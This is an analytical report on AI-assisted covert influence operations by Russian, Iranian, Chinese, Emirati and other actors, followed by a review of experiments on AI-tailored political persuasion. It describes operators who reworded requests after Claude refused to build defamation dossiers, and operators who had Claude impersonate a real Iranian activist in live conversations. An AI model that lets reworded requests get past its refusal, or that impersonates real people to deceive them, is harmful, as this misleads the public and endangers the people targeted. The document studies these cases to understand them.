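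OpenAI has a commercial interest in this subject because it depends on data centres, but it acknowledges that Americans' worries about energy prices are sincere and that the operators were exploiting them. It notes that China's strategy for such operations favours locally run Chinese open-weight models. American AI companies cannot see that work, so their reports probably miss many Chinese operations, including any that succeeded.

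### The International Burke Institute

The Russian operation behind the International Burke Institute put most of its effort into a website that was not written with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) examined 36 articles credited to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. The institute's country reports, based on its "sovereignty index", were mostly hostile to Western governments.

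Operators in Russia used ChatGPT mainly to promote the site. They asked for posts and replies, mostly in English, for Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn, and told the model to hide any sign that the writer was Russian. One operator also wrote German posts for a Telegram channel called *Lahme Ente* ("lame duck"), which attacked Ukraine and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen channels about Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and asked for regular Russian-language summaries of those channels.

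Brandt argues in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that AI let the operators promote the institute in several languages without the mistakes that used to expose such campaigns. That seems right about the posts, but the rest of the operation contained plenty of mistakes. One article on the website called Germany's governing parties "the Svetofor coalition". Germans called them the traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colours, and *svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light". A Telegram channel posing as an American news outlet promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

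In an unsigned statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, the institute "strongly rejects" the French newspaper *Le Monde*'s account of OpenAI's findings. It describes itself as a publisher of original research that also keeps a library of other scholars' work "with full source attribution". The food scientist's article is hard to reconcile with that description. Brandt, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, says that at least three of the council's current and former experts appeared on the site without ever having heard of the institute. The statement also did not address UNICEF's denial that it was a partner of the institute.

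It is less certain who controlled the institute. OpenAI traced the promotional accounts to Russia but found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. It could not determine how these people were connected to the operators. *Der Spiegel* linked the institute to Dor Moriah, an Israeli charity with alleged ties to Russia's foreign ministry. Neither organisation responded to requests for comment, according to Ynet's *OpenAI exposes Russian influence campaign built around Israel-based think tank*.

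Typical posts got few views. The Telegram channels did better, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

### Dark Clark

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described another Russian group, which the company named Dark Clark. The group mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, but it also tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to translate and edit documents (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*).

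The name came from "Mia Clark", an invented woman through whom the operators ran a research organisation called the Social Research Center. Using this persona, they hired researchers in Latin America, paid their salaries and directed their work on relations between India and the region. The centre published more than 60 articles, many containing original research. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that OpenAI concluded the researchers worked in good faith and did not know their employer was Russian. The operators presumably wanted a respectable organisation they could use for other purposes.

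The operation's best-known success was a hoax in Peru. The operators said that in May 2026 they emailed schools from an address that seemed to belong to Lima's education authority and told them to hold events about Ukraine. The events were to feature Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The operators reported that some schools complied and sent back photographs, and a Peruvian newspaper confirmed one such event. The story then reached the Polish press, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's admirers from the country.

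NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains that this politician's response made Dark Clark the widest-reaching operation OpenAI had found. It was also the first operation OpenAI had disrupted that it rated Category Five. OpenAI based that rating on independent reporting as well as the operators' claims, which were often unreliable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

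The operators used ChatGPT to create forged "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings for the campaign, but they mostly used it for other tasks. Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher who studied the IRA's tweets, told NPR that the operators were using AI as a shortcut, as many office workers do, and that doing so helped get them caught.

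The operators may have belonged to Politology. They claimed credit for work previously linked to it, including a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs. OpenAI could not tell whether the two groups overlapped or the operators were boasting about someone else's work. Lautman notes that investigators had already found invoices showing that Politology paid for both ChatGPT and Claude.

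### Did the widest reach depend on AI?

OpenAI's October report also covered an Iranian operation it called Bogus Bylines. The operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the conflict with the United States and write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles. Antoniuk reports that one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, though far fewer people may have read the articles. The operation looked like the work of a company for hire, but OpenAI could not identify the company.

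| Operation | Audiences | What AI did | What people did | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LKM Company | Readers in about 20 languages | Wrote and slanted articles | Chose the audiences and slants | Two |
| Iranian institutions | Iranians and foreign publics, in six languages | Wrote plans and tailored posts | Rewrote official statements and paid for promotion | Three |
| Russian state media | Moldova, Latin America, Africa and RT's global audience | Translated and edited copy | Edited and broadcast it | Not rated |
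| Radio Lengo Songo | Central African Republic | Wrote scripts and ranked staff | Set the topics and ran the station | Four |
| Posts on data centres | Americans and Chinese people abroad | Wrote comments and edited images | Planned the campaign and posed as Americans | Not rated |
| Burke Institute | Several Western countries and Turkey | Wrote promotional posts | Copied articles and ran Telegram channels | Low Three |
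| Dark Clark | Latin America | Mostly wrote internal reports | Fooled schools, hired researchers and placed stories | Five |
| Bogus Bylines | English and Persian readers | Polished articles and wrote comments | Posed as journalists and approached editors | Four for articles, Two for comments |

LKM Company worked in the most languages but reached almost nobody, while the three operations with the highest ratings got their material into outlets that already had audiences. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI found a similar pattern among the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years, where those that got content into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. Anthropic likewise found the widest real audiences where state media distributed the content. In 2024 comments carried by LAist, Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI,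 called distribution the operators' main challenge.

These ratings do not measure uplift, meaning how much more an operation could do with AI than without it. AI probably added little to Radio Lengo Songo's reach, because the station had been on air since 2017. Claude made it cheaper to fill the schedule and supervise the staff. Dark Clark's Peruvian hoax needed a convincing email in Spanish, schools that obeyed it and journalists willing to cover the result. ChatGPT might have helped with the email, but a fluent Spanish speaker could have written it in a few minutes.

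Operators can also pay to have articles published. According to Forbidden Stories, the leaked documents show that Politology often spent more than $300,000 a month on this, with payments of up to $600 in Benin, $2,500 in Argentina and $10,000 for an article on Libya. The few cents it costs to generate the text with a model add little to these prices.

Bogus Bylines is the strongest case for thinking that AI extended an operation's reach. NPR reports that *Middle East Monitor*, a British outlet, published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors. Linvill thinks that an Iranian operation would have struggled to write such convincing English a few years ago, and that AI was more than a shortcut because it helped get the articles into legitimate outlets. However, one persona posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can publish without prior review.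 From the first article in July 2025 to the latest in October 2026, the operation averaged six or seven a month, which one skilled freelancer could have written. AI therefore seems to have helped the operators more by improving their English than by increasing their output. They also used ChatGPT to produce batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies.

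## Documented operations that targeted by district, belief and individual

LKM Company and Dark Clark aimed their material at whole countries or language groups. Other operators have tried to target the voters of one constituency, the supporters of one party or a single named person, which requires more knowledge about the people involved.

Anthropic found such operations in Malaysia, Bangladesh, Iran and the Gulf, but again saw more of their preparation than their results. Most of the evidence about GoLaxy, a Beijing company, comes from leaked files, some of which its staff wrote to win support and money.

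### Malaysia's 222 constituencies

The operators of a commercial platform used Claude to build a system that combined Malaysian census and electoral data with millions of voter records. The system covered all 222 parliamentary constituencies and focused on race, religion and royalty, the country's most sensitive political subjects. Malaysia has a Muslim Malay majority, large Chinese and Indian minorities, and nine hereditary rulers who take turns as king. The mix of voters varies a good deal from one constituency to the next.

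Anthropic linked the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, and said the company sold access to it. The operators publicly presented the platform as a defence against disinformation, but in their documents they called it a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

The operators also ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X and a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse, whose domain dates from May 2026. They took real Malaysian reporting, had Claude rewrite it several times and published it on the site under invented bylines. They also republished articles from Russian and Chinese state media there without naming the source. They had Claude work on dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and several civil-society organisations. Claude searched for evidence of the allegations and found none. It identified one dossier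 as material for political defamation and refused some of the work, but the operators softened their wording and kept building the dossiers.

The accounts, the news site and a YouTube channel with a single video all appeared online. How the operators used the constituency data is less clear. Anthropic writes that they profiled and targeted voters constituency by constituency, but it does not describe any post written for a particular one. Fake accounts on X would have given them little control over which constituency saw such a post. A thousand accounts spread evenly would be fewer than five per constituency.

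The operators seem to have used the accounts mainly to make other people's posts look popular. They could set the number of artificial views for each target, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. Anthropic does not suggest that he knew about it. The operators' dashboard recorded figures in the millions for a senior government official's account, but Anthropic could not verify them. Even if the figures were accurate, they would count activity that the fake accounts had generated. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale, with no sign that it had spread into real communities.

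The Istanbul company denies that it was involved in, knew about or approved the operation, according to Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026). If that is true, someone may have used its name or systems without permission. Malaysian politicians called for a joint investigation and stronger laws before the next general election, according to The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026).

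The national communications regulator, from which the operators had sought a contract, is responsible for the investigation. CNA's *AI firm Anthropic says it disrupted election manipulation operation targeting voters* (2026) describes the attempt to get that contract as unsuccessful, although Anthropic wrote only that it had found no evidence of success. By mid-November the Malaysian government had asked Anthropic for information, according to an AFP story in Tjekdet's *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026). Morden's *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response* (2026) reported that, as of 23 November, the regulator had made no progress and was still waiting for a response.

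### Invented news for Bangladeshi villages

A single operator in Gaibandha, a district in northern Bangladesh, chose an audience by party, place and literacy. The audience was rural supporters of the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising. Many could not read well, so the operator turned stories into audio and video for livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. In the operator's words, the news had to be "hot and aggressive" and simple, "so even village people understand".

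An operator used a program to request Bengali material from Claude in batches. Each batch had 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 picture descriptions, which the operator probably passed to another company's model. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. The stories accused rival parties, the interim government and student protest leaders of being foreign agents or of wanting Taliban-style rule, and the operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts and scheduled YouTube videos well in advance.

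The operator wrote for one segment and changed the reading level, medium and emotional tone to suit it. This did not require a profile of any individual. Viewers presumably sorted themselves by choosing which channels to watch.

Anthropic found matching videos on several channels across all three platforms but could not identify the channels that had published the operation's full output. It found no evidence of a wider audience and gave no viewing figures. It still rated the operation Category Three, one category above the Malaysian platform, which had a thousand accounts. Anthropic found no proof that the Awami League had directed or paid for the work. Some stories suited India's interests, but Anthropic found no sign of state backing.

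### Sorting Iranians one at a time

In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that had used Claude to classify individual social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Anthropic linked the account to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. Claude read about 25 posts at a time and estimated each writer's location, political leaning and demographic group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural), with a confidence rating for each estimate.

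Staab and Lee had tested this kind of inference on Reddit users, and a company was now building it into a product. Anthropic does not report how often the labels were right. The product also wrote briefings in formal Arabic that recommended counterarguments, and the operators had prepared more than 255 fake accounts. Anthropic caught the work at a pilot stage and does not think anyone had used the accounts.

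Another network did speak to people inside Iran. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, and at least four of the network's operators worked for media outlets belonging to the group's political wing. The operators collected material from more than 500 social media channels, built profiles of people inside Iran, and then grouped them by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history, probably to tailor messages to them.

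The operators also copied a real activist's personal Telegram account. They had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to learn how he wrote, and told it in Persian that it was now him. Claude then held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise the account was AI-assisted. The operators analysed 51,944 archived messages from these conversations and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

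Of these cases, this is the clearest example of personalised messages reaching their intended recipients. The operators used an existing relationship, so they did not have to win followers or rely on a recommendation system. Whether the conversations changed anyone's mind is unknown. Anthropic rated the network Category Two, but the Breakout Scale is poorly suited to private conversations. Someone in Iran who has been arrested before could be in danger if a frank conversation ended up in an opposition group's files, whether or not it persuaded them.

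The network also ran Instagram accounts and adjusted their posts for different audiences. The first posts left out the group's name to look like neutral news. The operators used AI-generated speakers who looked like ordinary Iranians to promote the programme of Maryam Rajavi, the political wing's president. They also changed the 2022 protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" to "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". Anthropic could not confirm how much real engagement these accounts attracted.

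People supervised the work closely. A committee approved material, and correctors passed drafts to managers. The operators shared an AI agent that kept lists of approved sources and banned words between sessions, so it could keep producing posts without someone directing each session. Anthropic thinks the group's leaders likely assigned the work, but could not verify how much control those leaders had.

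### Files on European lawmakers

A single Claude user ran a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) opposes. Anthropic linked the operation with high confidence to UAE government officials, and the user's standing instructions named senior officials as the intended readers of the work.

The user compiled detailed files on 18 of the 720 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists. Other files covered UN Special Rapporteurs (independent experts who report to the UN on human rights) who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. Anthropic could not confirm that any of the files reached their intended readers, and it describes no message written for any of the 18 lawmakers. Lobbyists keep similar notes on politicians they hope to meet. The files show whom the user was interested in but are not evidence that anyone approached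 them.

The user also wrote testimony for two named people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, as though they were independent witnesses to the war in Sudan. Neither speech was to mention the UAE. Anthropic is inconsistent about whether the testimony was delivered. It refers in its summary of trends to ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but says in its account of this case that it cannot confirm that any testimony reached its audience.

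The part of the operation known to have run in public was the least tailored. The user managed about 300 fake influencer accounts. On 4 June 2026, accounts on X posted nearly identical graphics blaming the Sudanese branch of the Brotherhood for instability in the region. Anthropic rated the operation Category Three and said a higher rating would have required evidence of broad public attention or an effect on policy.

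### What GoLaxy collected

In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a technologist at Vanderbilt University (not the Goldstein who tested GPT-3's propaganda), a link to 399 pages of files, nearly all in Chinese. His colleague Brett Benson, a political scientist who speaks Mandarin, was at first "very skeptical", according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. The two later published the files through the university. In their introduction to *The GoLaxy Documents*, they describe a company that "deploys AI-driven propaganda at scale".

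An employee angry about pay and conditions appears to have leaked the files, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). A research institute connected to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010. The company sells software that monitors public opinion, and in the files its staff promote a product called the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro.

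According to the files, GoLaxy took in 1.8 million articles a day from the Chinese service WeChat, four million posts from X and 10,000 from Facebook. It claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress, though Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* puts the figure at no fewer than 117 sitting lawmakers. All those listed were Republicans, but The New York Times thought the company had probably collected information on Democrats too. GoLaxy also tracked more than 2,000 other American political and public figures, and 4,000 right-wing influencers and supporters of Donald Trump.

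GoLaxy's "profiles" may have been less detailed than the word suggests. In one design document, GoLaxy staff specified that the system should store details about each monitored account, including name, sex, birthday, email address, location and number of followers. Further pages would show when the person posted and about what. Much of this is visible on a politician's public page. The Times found nothing in the files showing how detailed the information on American politicians was or what the company did with it.

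A specification from March 2024 includes a section on the American presidential election, with screens for swing states, candidates' schedules and the characteristics of each side's supporters. GoLaxy planned to take several figures from ABC News's website and enter others by hand if it could not collect them automatically. The section covers monitoring the election and has no screen for sending messages. Former US officials told the Times they had seen no evidence of a GoLaxy influence operation in the United States.

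### What GoLaxy sold and what it used

The strongest claims about GoPro come from scripts for presentations to the leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In them, GoLaxy's team of about 50 said it had monitored 9.66 million Twitter users, along with 180,000 in Hong Kong. From these it had picked out more than 3,000 people arguing over subjects such as Hong Kong's national security law, and more than 100 opinion leaders. It also claimed to have built "several hundred" humanlike automated accounts on Twitter, Facebook and Telegram. Parts of the system were supposedly already in use at the Chinese government's office for Hong Kong and Macao, the Ministry of State Security and several military units.

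The speakers wanted more support, so they had reason to exaggerate. They also admitted that their work was at an early stage and that the system still fell short of what the state needed. They described the security law as recent, which dates the scripts to around 2020, about two years before ChatGPT. The writing tools they mentioned could continue a sentence, reword a draft in several ways or produce a longer text. DeepSeek did not exist in 2020, although The Record describes personas that run on its model. GoLaxy's public platform adopted the model later.

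The New York Times concluded from the files that, in Hong Kong, GoLaxy had identified the 180,000 accounts and then spread messages playing down opposition to the law. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* more cautiously describes campaigns that the company "apparently deployed" in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Former US officials told the Times that American spy agencies had information confirming GoLaxy's work for Chinese intelligence. Their account supports the company's claims about its customers, but it does not show what messages anyone in Hong Kong received.

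In a weekly report from December 2023, six weeks before Taiwan's presidential election, GoLaxy's analysts counted 634,448 articles, posts and reactions and sorted the discussion by the three main political camps. They found that only 6% of the reaction to one opposition proposal, letting mainland Chinese students work in Taiwan, was positive. They recommended that China mobilise an "online army" to rebut the governing party's charge that the opposition was selling out Taiwan. This advice concerned three large camps rather than individuals. The analysts did not report that anyone had followed it, and the governing party kept the presidency. The Times could not tell from the files whether the company had used GoPro to write and send targeted propaganda automatically.

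The files also include one campaign with a visible outcome. During China's Covid lockdowns, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of the government's pandemic policy. According to The New York Times, the campaign did not seem to make much difference, and public opposition eventually forced the government to change course.

GoLaxy denies nearly all of this. It told the Times that it had not created a bot network or a psychological profiling system, had done no work on Hong Kong or any election, and was not affiliated with any government body. It said its products were based mainly on open-source data "without specially collecting data targeting U.S. officials", and called the newspaper's information "misinformation". GoLaxy removed references to its national security work from its website after the Times contacted it. If the files are genuine, the denial cannot be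 entirely true, because the report on Taiwan's election has the company's name and a date at the end, and GoLaxy's own staff described the automated accounts.

Goldstein sees the main novelty in "the ability to tailor messaging down to the individual", which he said had not been done before. He told The Record that ten years ago he would have grouped people using 10 or 20 variables. He said generative AI can create personas tailored to the individual, but qualified this with "in theory". In a later paper, *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, Benson and Goldstein (2026) write that GoLaxy "claims" to have worked for Chinese intelligence and military institutions, but they still treat the files as showing that GoLaxy used profiles to manipulate people.

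Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, compared the files with Chinese company websites and procurement records and reached a more modest conclusion. The fake accounts in the files were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be part of sophisticated campaigns. Systems that could run without people were mostly still being tested. GoLaxy had struggled to create convincing personas on Facebook and was short of money. Accounts that behaved more like people were more likely to survive but harder to run in large numbers. Ohlberg adds that GoLaxy is one of many Chinese firms in this business, most of which make their money by monitoring opinion for local governments, hospitals and universities.

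### What the same number of people could have done

One way to judge how much AI added is to estimate how long the same work would take by hand. The times per item in this table are assumptions, and a skilled team might be faster:

| Task | Assumed time by hand | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the exile network's 51,944 messages | 10 seconds each | 144 hours |
| Compiling files on 18 European lawmakers | Two working days each | 288 hours |
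| Writing the Bangladeshi operator's 300 stories and 1,500 headlines | One hour per story, two minutes per headline | 350 hours |
| Profiling Malaysia's 222 constituencies | One working day each | 1,776 hours |
| Reading one post from each of GoLaxy's 9.66 million Twitter users | 10 seconds each | 26,833 hours |

The Iranian exile network had at least four people, who could have read all the messages in 36 hours each. Four fluent Persian speakers could also impersonate an activist and handle a few dozen contacts without AI. Claude probably made the imitation more consistent and let the operators answer several people at once, but a human team of the same size could have done most of this more slowly.

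Political parties routinely profile constituencies, and five people could profile all 222 in about nine weeks. Anthropic does not say how many people worked on the Malaysian platform, so a fair comparison isn't possible. Claude's larger contribution may have been the software, since the operators used it to build the targeting system, the dashboards and the tools for running fake accounts. A small team without good programmers would have struggled to build these without Claude.

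One person writing full time could have produced the text for the Bangladesh operation in about nine weeks. Illustrating it, recording it and making the videos would have taken much longer, so the operator probably did more than one person could have done without AI. But a handful of people with a microphone and stock photographs could have done something similar.

The UAE-linked user is a stronger case. One person wrote UN testimony, reports for a fake human rights organisation and dossiers on lawmakers and officials, while also managing about 300 accounts. The files on the 18 lawmakers alone would have taken more than seven weeks by hand. But a government can afford to hire researchers, so AI may have added less to this operation's capabilities than to those of the operator in Gaibandha.

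GoLaxy's monitoring is the only task in the table that was plainly beyond a human team of the same size. Its 50 staff would have needed 67 working days to read one post from each account. However, GoLaxy was already monitoring these accounts around 2020 with software that counted and sorted posts, so the work relied little on generative AI. In comments carried by Defense One, Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, accepted that AI can augment influence operations but said "it remains unclear whether it increases their impact".

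A language barrier can limit an operation more than a lack of time. In a spying operation that Anthropic linked to the Chinese government's interests, an operator who knew no Arabic spent several days trying to recruit people in Syria to report on Uyghur fighters. Claude drafted the messages in the regional dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. The operator could not have done this alone even with more time, but could have hired an Arabic speaker. The exile network's operators already worked in Persian, so they did not face this barrier.

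## Whether a message matched to a trait persuades more than a general one

None of the operations described so far shows whether tailoring worked, because nobody compared the results with those of a general message. Researchers have made that comparison with volunteers, mostly using adverts and short political arguments.

A general message can be persuasive enough to be hard to improve on. Untailored propaganda articles written by GPT-3, for example, raised Americans' agreement with their claims by about 19 percentage points. Tailoring is worth the effort only if it adds to an effect like that.

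### What targeting can add

The gain from targeting is the average effect when each person gets the best message for their segment, minus the average effect of the single best message for everyone:

$$G = \sum_s w_s \max_m e(m,s) \; - \; \max_m \sum_s w_s\, e(m,s)$$

Here *w* is the share of the public in segment *s*, and *e*(*m*, *s*) is the persuasive effect of message *m* on that segment, in percentage points.

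Suppose a council wants support for a new bus lane, and half the town drives to work. Message A says the lane will shorten traffic jams, and message B says it will make buses more punctual.

| | Effect on drivers | Effect on non-drivers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A for everyone | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Message B for everyone | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| A for drivers, B for non-drivers | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

Targeting gains half a point over sending everyone message A, so most of the 3.5 points come from having a good message.

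The council also has to know who drives. If it puts a quarter of each group in the wrong segment, the effect on drivers falls to 3.5 and the effect on non-drivers to 2.75, an average of 3.125. If it gets a third of people wrong, the average falls to 3, which is no better than sending everyone message A, and with more errors than that, targeting does worse. Errors on this scale are realistic. A personality prediction that correlates at 0.40 with people's real scores, about as well as models did with Facebook data, puts roughly 37% of people in the wrong half of the population.

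Targeting also gains nothing when the same message works best on both groups. If message A moved non-drivers by 3.5 points, sending it to everyone would work best, even though drivers would still respond more strongly. Earlier research on political messages, including 59 randomised experiments with adverts, suggests that it is uncommon for groups to differ in which message works best on them.

The example also shows how an experiment can overstate the benefit of targeting. Suppose researchers compare matched messages with mismatched ones, so that drivers in the mismatched group get B and non-drivers get A. The mismatched messages have an average effect of 2, so matching appears to add 1.5 points, three times the real gain over message A. Many of the experiments on personality made this comparison.

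### Choosing among existing adverts

*Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) came closest to measuring *G*, though its messages were not written by AI. It tested video adverts about two policies, an immigration bill called the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021 and a universal basic income. According to MIT News' *Study*, the researchers first showed more than 23,000 people either one of many adverts or some basic information about the policy. They then used the responses to train a machine-learning model to identify which adverts worked best on which kinds of people.

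More than 5,000 other people then took part in a simulated campaign. Some saw the advert that had done best overall, some saw one picked at random, and some saw one the model picked for them based on one to four of their characteristics. A control group again got only basic information.

Targeting by a single characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best overall advert. If that advert moved people by 3 points, a 70% improvement would add about 2 more. Targeting by further characteristics, such as age and moral values, did not make it more effective. The advantage of targeting differed substantially between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign. David Rand, one of the researchers, concluded that targeting is often worthwhile but "clearly not mind control".

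Rand also pointed out that a company selling goods online learns who bought them and can adjust its adverts, while a political campaign rarely learns whose mind it changed. This lack of feedback is a bigger problem for a covert operation. An operator can now generate a hundred versions of a story for a few dollars, but without data on how people respond, it has to guess which version suits whom. Tappin and colleagues needed 23,000 people to find out which advert suited whom, on two subjects in one country.

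### Adverts written for a personality

Language models can make that guess automatically. Several teams of psychologists have tested how well the models guess personality, which was the basis of Cambridge Analytica's sales pitch. The psychologists usually measure five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel negative emotions).

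*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments with 1,788 people in total. In one, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone adverts for people with opposite traits, such as outgoing and reserved. Participants said which advert in each pair was more persuasive and filled in a personality questionnaire. Extraverts tended to prefer the advert for extraverts, and open people the one for open people, but agreeable people showed no preference for theirs. Appeals for climate action that invoked loyalty, fairness or authority did better with people who held that value, but appeals to care and purity did not. Across the seven experiments, 30 of 33 effects were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

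Only the last of these experiments included general adverts. ChatGPT wrote each of 297 people one advert for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike trainers, both aimed at that person's most distinctive trait. The researchers had first tried giving it whole personality profiles, but it tended to write one sentence per trait. Among people rating their first advert for the trip, those who saw a tailored one said they would pay $117 more than those who saw a general one. For the trainers, the difference was about $5 and could have been chance. The general adverts came from a one-line request, and each participant saw one of five picked at random. The tailored Rome adverts beat an ordinary general advert, but might not have beaten the best one.

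*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found much smaller effects for openness alone. In four experiments, about 2,850 British participants rated political adverts on a scale from 1 to 5. A language model had estimated how strongly each advert would appeal to open people, and the researchers measured how far that score was from each reader's openness. With real Facebook adverts, each standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 or 0.08 points. The drop was 0.03 points with adverts that ChatGPT had rewritten for more or less open readers, and 0.01 with GPT-3's versions, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

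Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects can matter when a campaign reaches enough people. They simulated 100,000 readers and estimated that matching adverts to the readers' personalities would persuade an extra 2,490. But they counted readers as persuaded if they rated the advert above the middle of the scale, and people can think an advert is well made without changing their opinion or their vote.

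Three of the same researchers later tested whether a warning could protect people. In Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, some participants saw a pop-up warning with adverts tailored to their personality. Even with the warning, the tailored adverts were still more persuasive than untargeted ones.

### GPT-4 and ten facts about each reader

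Campaigns are more likely to know a voter's age and party than their openness to experience. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested messages tailored to facts like age and party, and measured people's support for a policy instead of asking them to rate a message.

The study's 8,587 American participants reported their age, sex, ethnicity, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. For most participants, a program passed between one and nine of these facts to GPT-4, which wrote a 200-word argument for that person on one of four issues. Others got an argument that GPT-4 had written without any of these facts, or one tailored to traits they didn't have. A control group read nothing. Everyone then answered five questions about the issue.

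| Argument | Average effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| General | 6.20 |
| Tailored to the reader's real traits | 4.83 |
| Tailored to false traits | 3.12 |

The general argument did best on average, though its lead over the correctly tailored one could have been due to chance (*P* = 0.226). That *P* value implies a plausible range for the effect of tailoring, from a loss of about 3.6 points to a gain of about 0.9. A large benefit from this kind of tailoring is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

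The results also varied by issue. On sanctions against China, the general argument moved people by 11.94 points and the tailored one by 7.29, a statistically significant difference. The general argument was also more persuasive on support for NATO. The tailored one was slightly more persuasive on digital privacy, but the difference was not significant. Neither had much effect on renewable energy, which most participants already supported. Giving GPT-4 nine facts instead of one made no detectable difference.

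Hackenburg and Margetts call the general argument the "best message", but they asked GPT-4 to write it and didn't first test it against other general arguments. One that had already beaten several others might have done even better.

They suggest several reasons for the result. The strongest points on an issue may be the same for everyone. GPT-4 may also have been wrong about what particular groups believe, or may have written for a stereotype of each group, much as simulated Americans in other studies were too similar to other members of their party. Readers noticed the tailoring slightly. Those who saw a correctly tailored argument were about 4 points more likely to say it would persuade someone "somewhat similar" to themselves, and 3 points more likely to think an AI had written it.

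*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle et al., 2025) reports a similar result from two survey experiments. AI-written arguments against participants' own positions generally shifted their attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points. Messages tailored to each participant were not detectably more persuasive than a single general one.

### Newer work on adverts and donations

The models in those experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and the quality of general messages has changed since. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) first tested personality with an older model, GPT-3.5, which wrote one-line phone adverts for open people and for people high in neuroticism. Among the 400 American participants, open people who saw the advert written for them rated the phone 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.71 from other people. The advert for people high in neuroticism did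 no better with them than with anyone else. The researchers did not test a general advert.

Their next experiment left out personality. They asked 800 people to choose between two adverts for the phone, one made by people and one made with AI, using recent models such as GPT-5. The AI adverts won 59.1% of the choices. They did best when they cited experts (63.0%) and had no clear lead when they advertised a limited-time offer (51.5%). Preferring one of two adverts is very different from changing one's mind, and none of these adverts were tailored. But if newer models write better general adverts, tailored ones will have to be more persuasive to outperform them.

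A tailored message can also be less persuasive if it leaves out what readers most need to know. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, ran three experiments with 618 people in China. In the first, GPT-4 wrote messages about smartwatches and flu vaccination for people high or low in openness, and for people high or low in conscientiousness. Matching worked for only one of the four combinations of trait and subject, conscientiousness and vaccination. Participants as a whole preferred the smartwatch advert written for less open people, which listed health data, calls and payments. The version for open people described the watch as a work of art and included little about what it did.

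Matching worked more consistently when the researchers kept the core facts fixed and had GPT-4 change only the style. Still, some styles suited a subject regardless of the reader. Both quiet and outgoing people preferred an outgoing style for music festivals, and readers generally favoured a warm, agreeable style for charity appeals. When the same message works best for every segment, targeting has no advantage.

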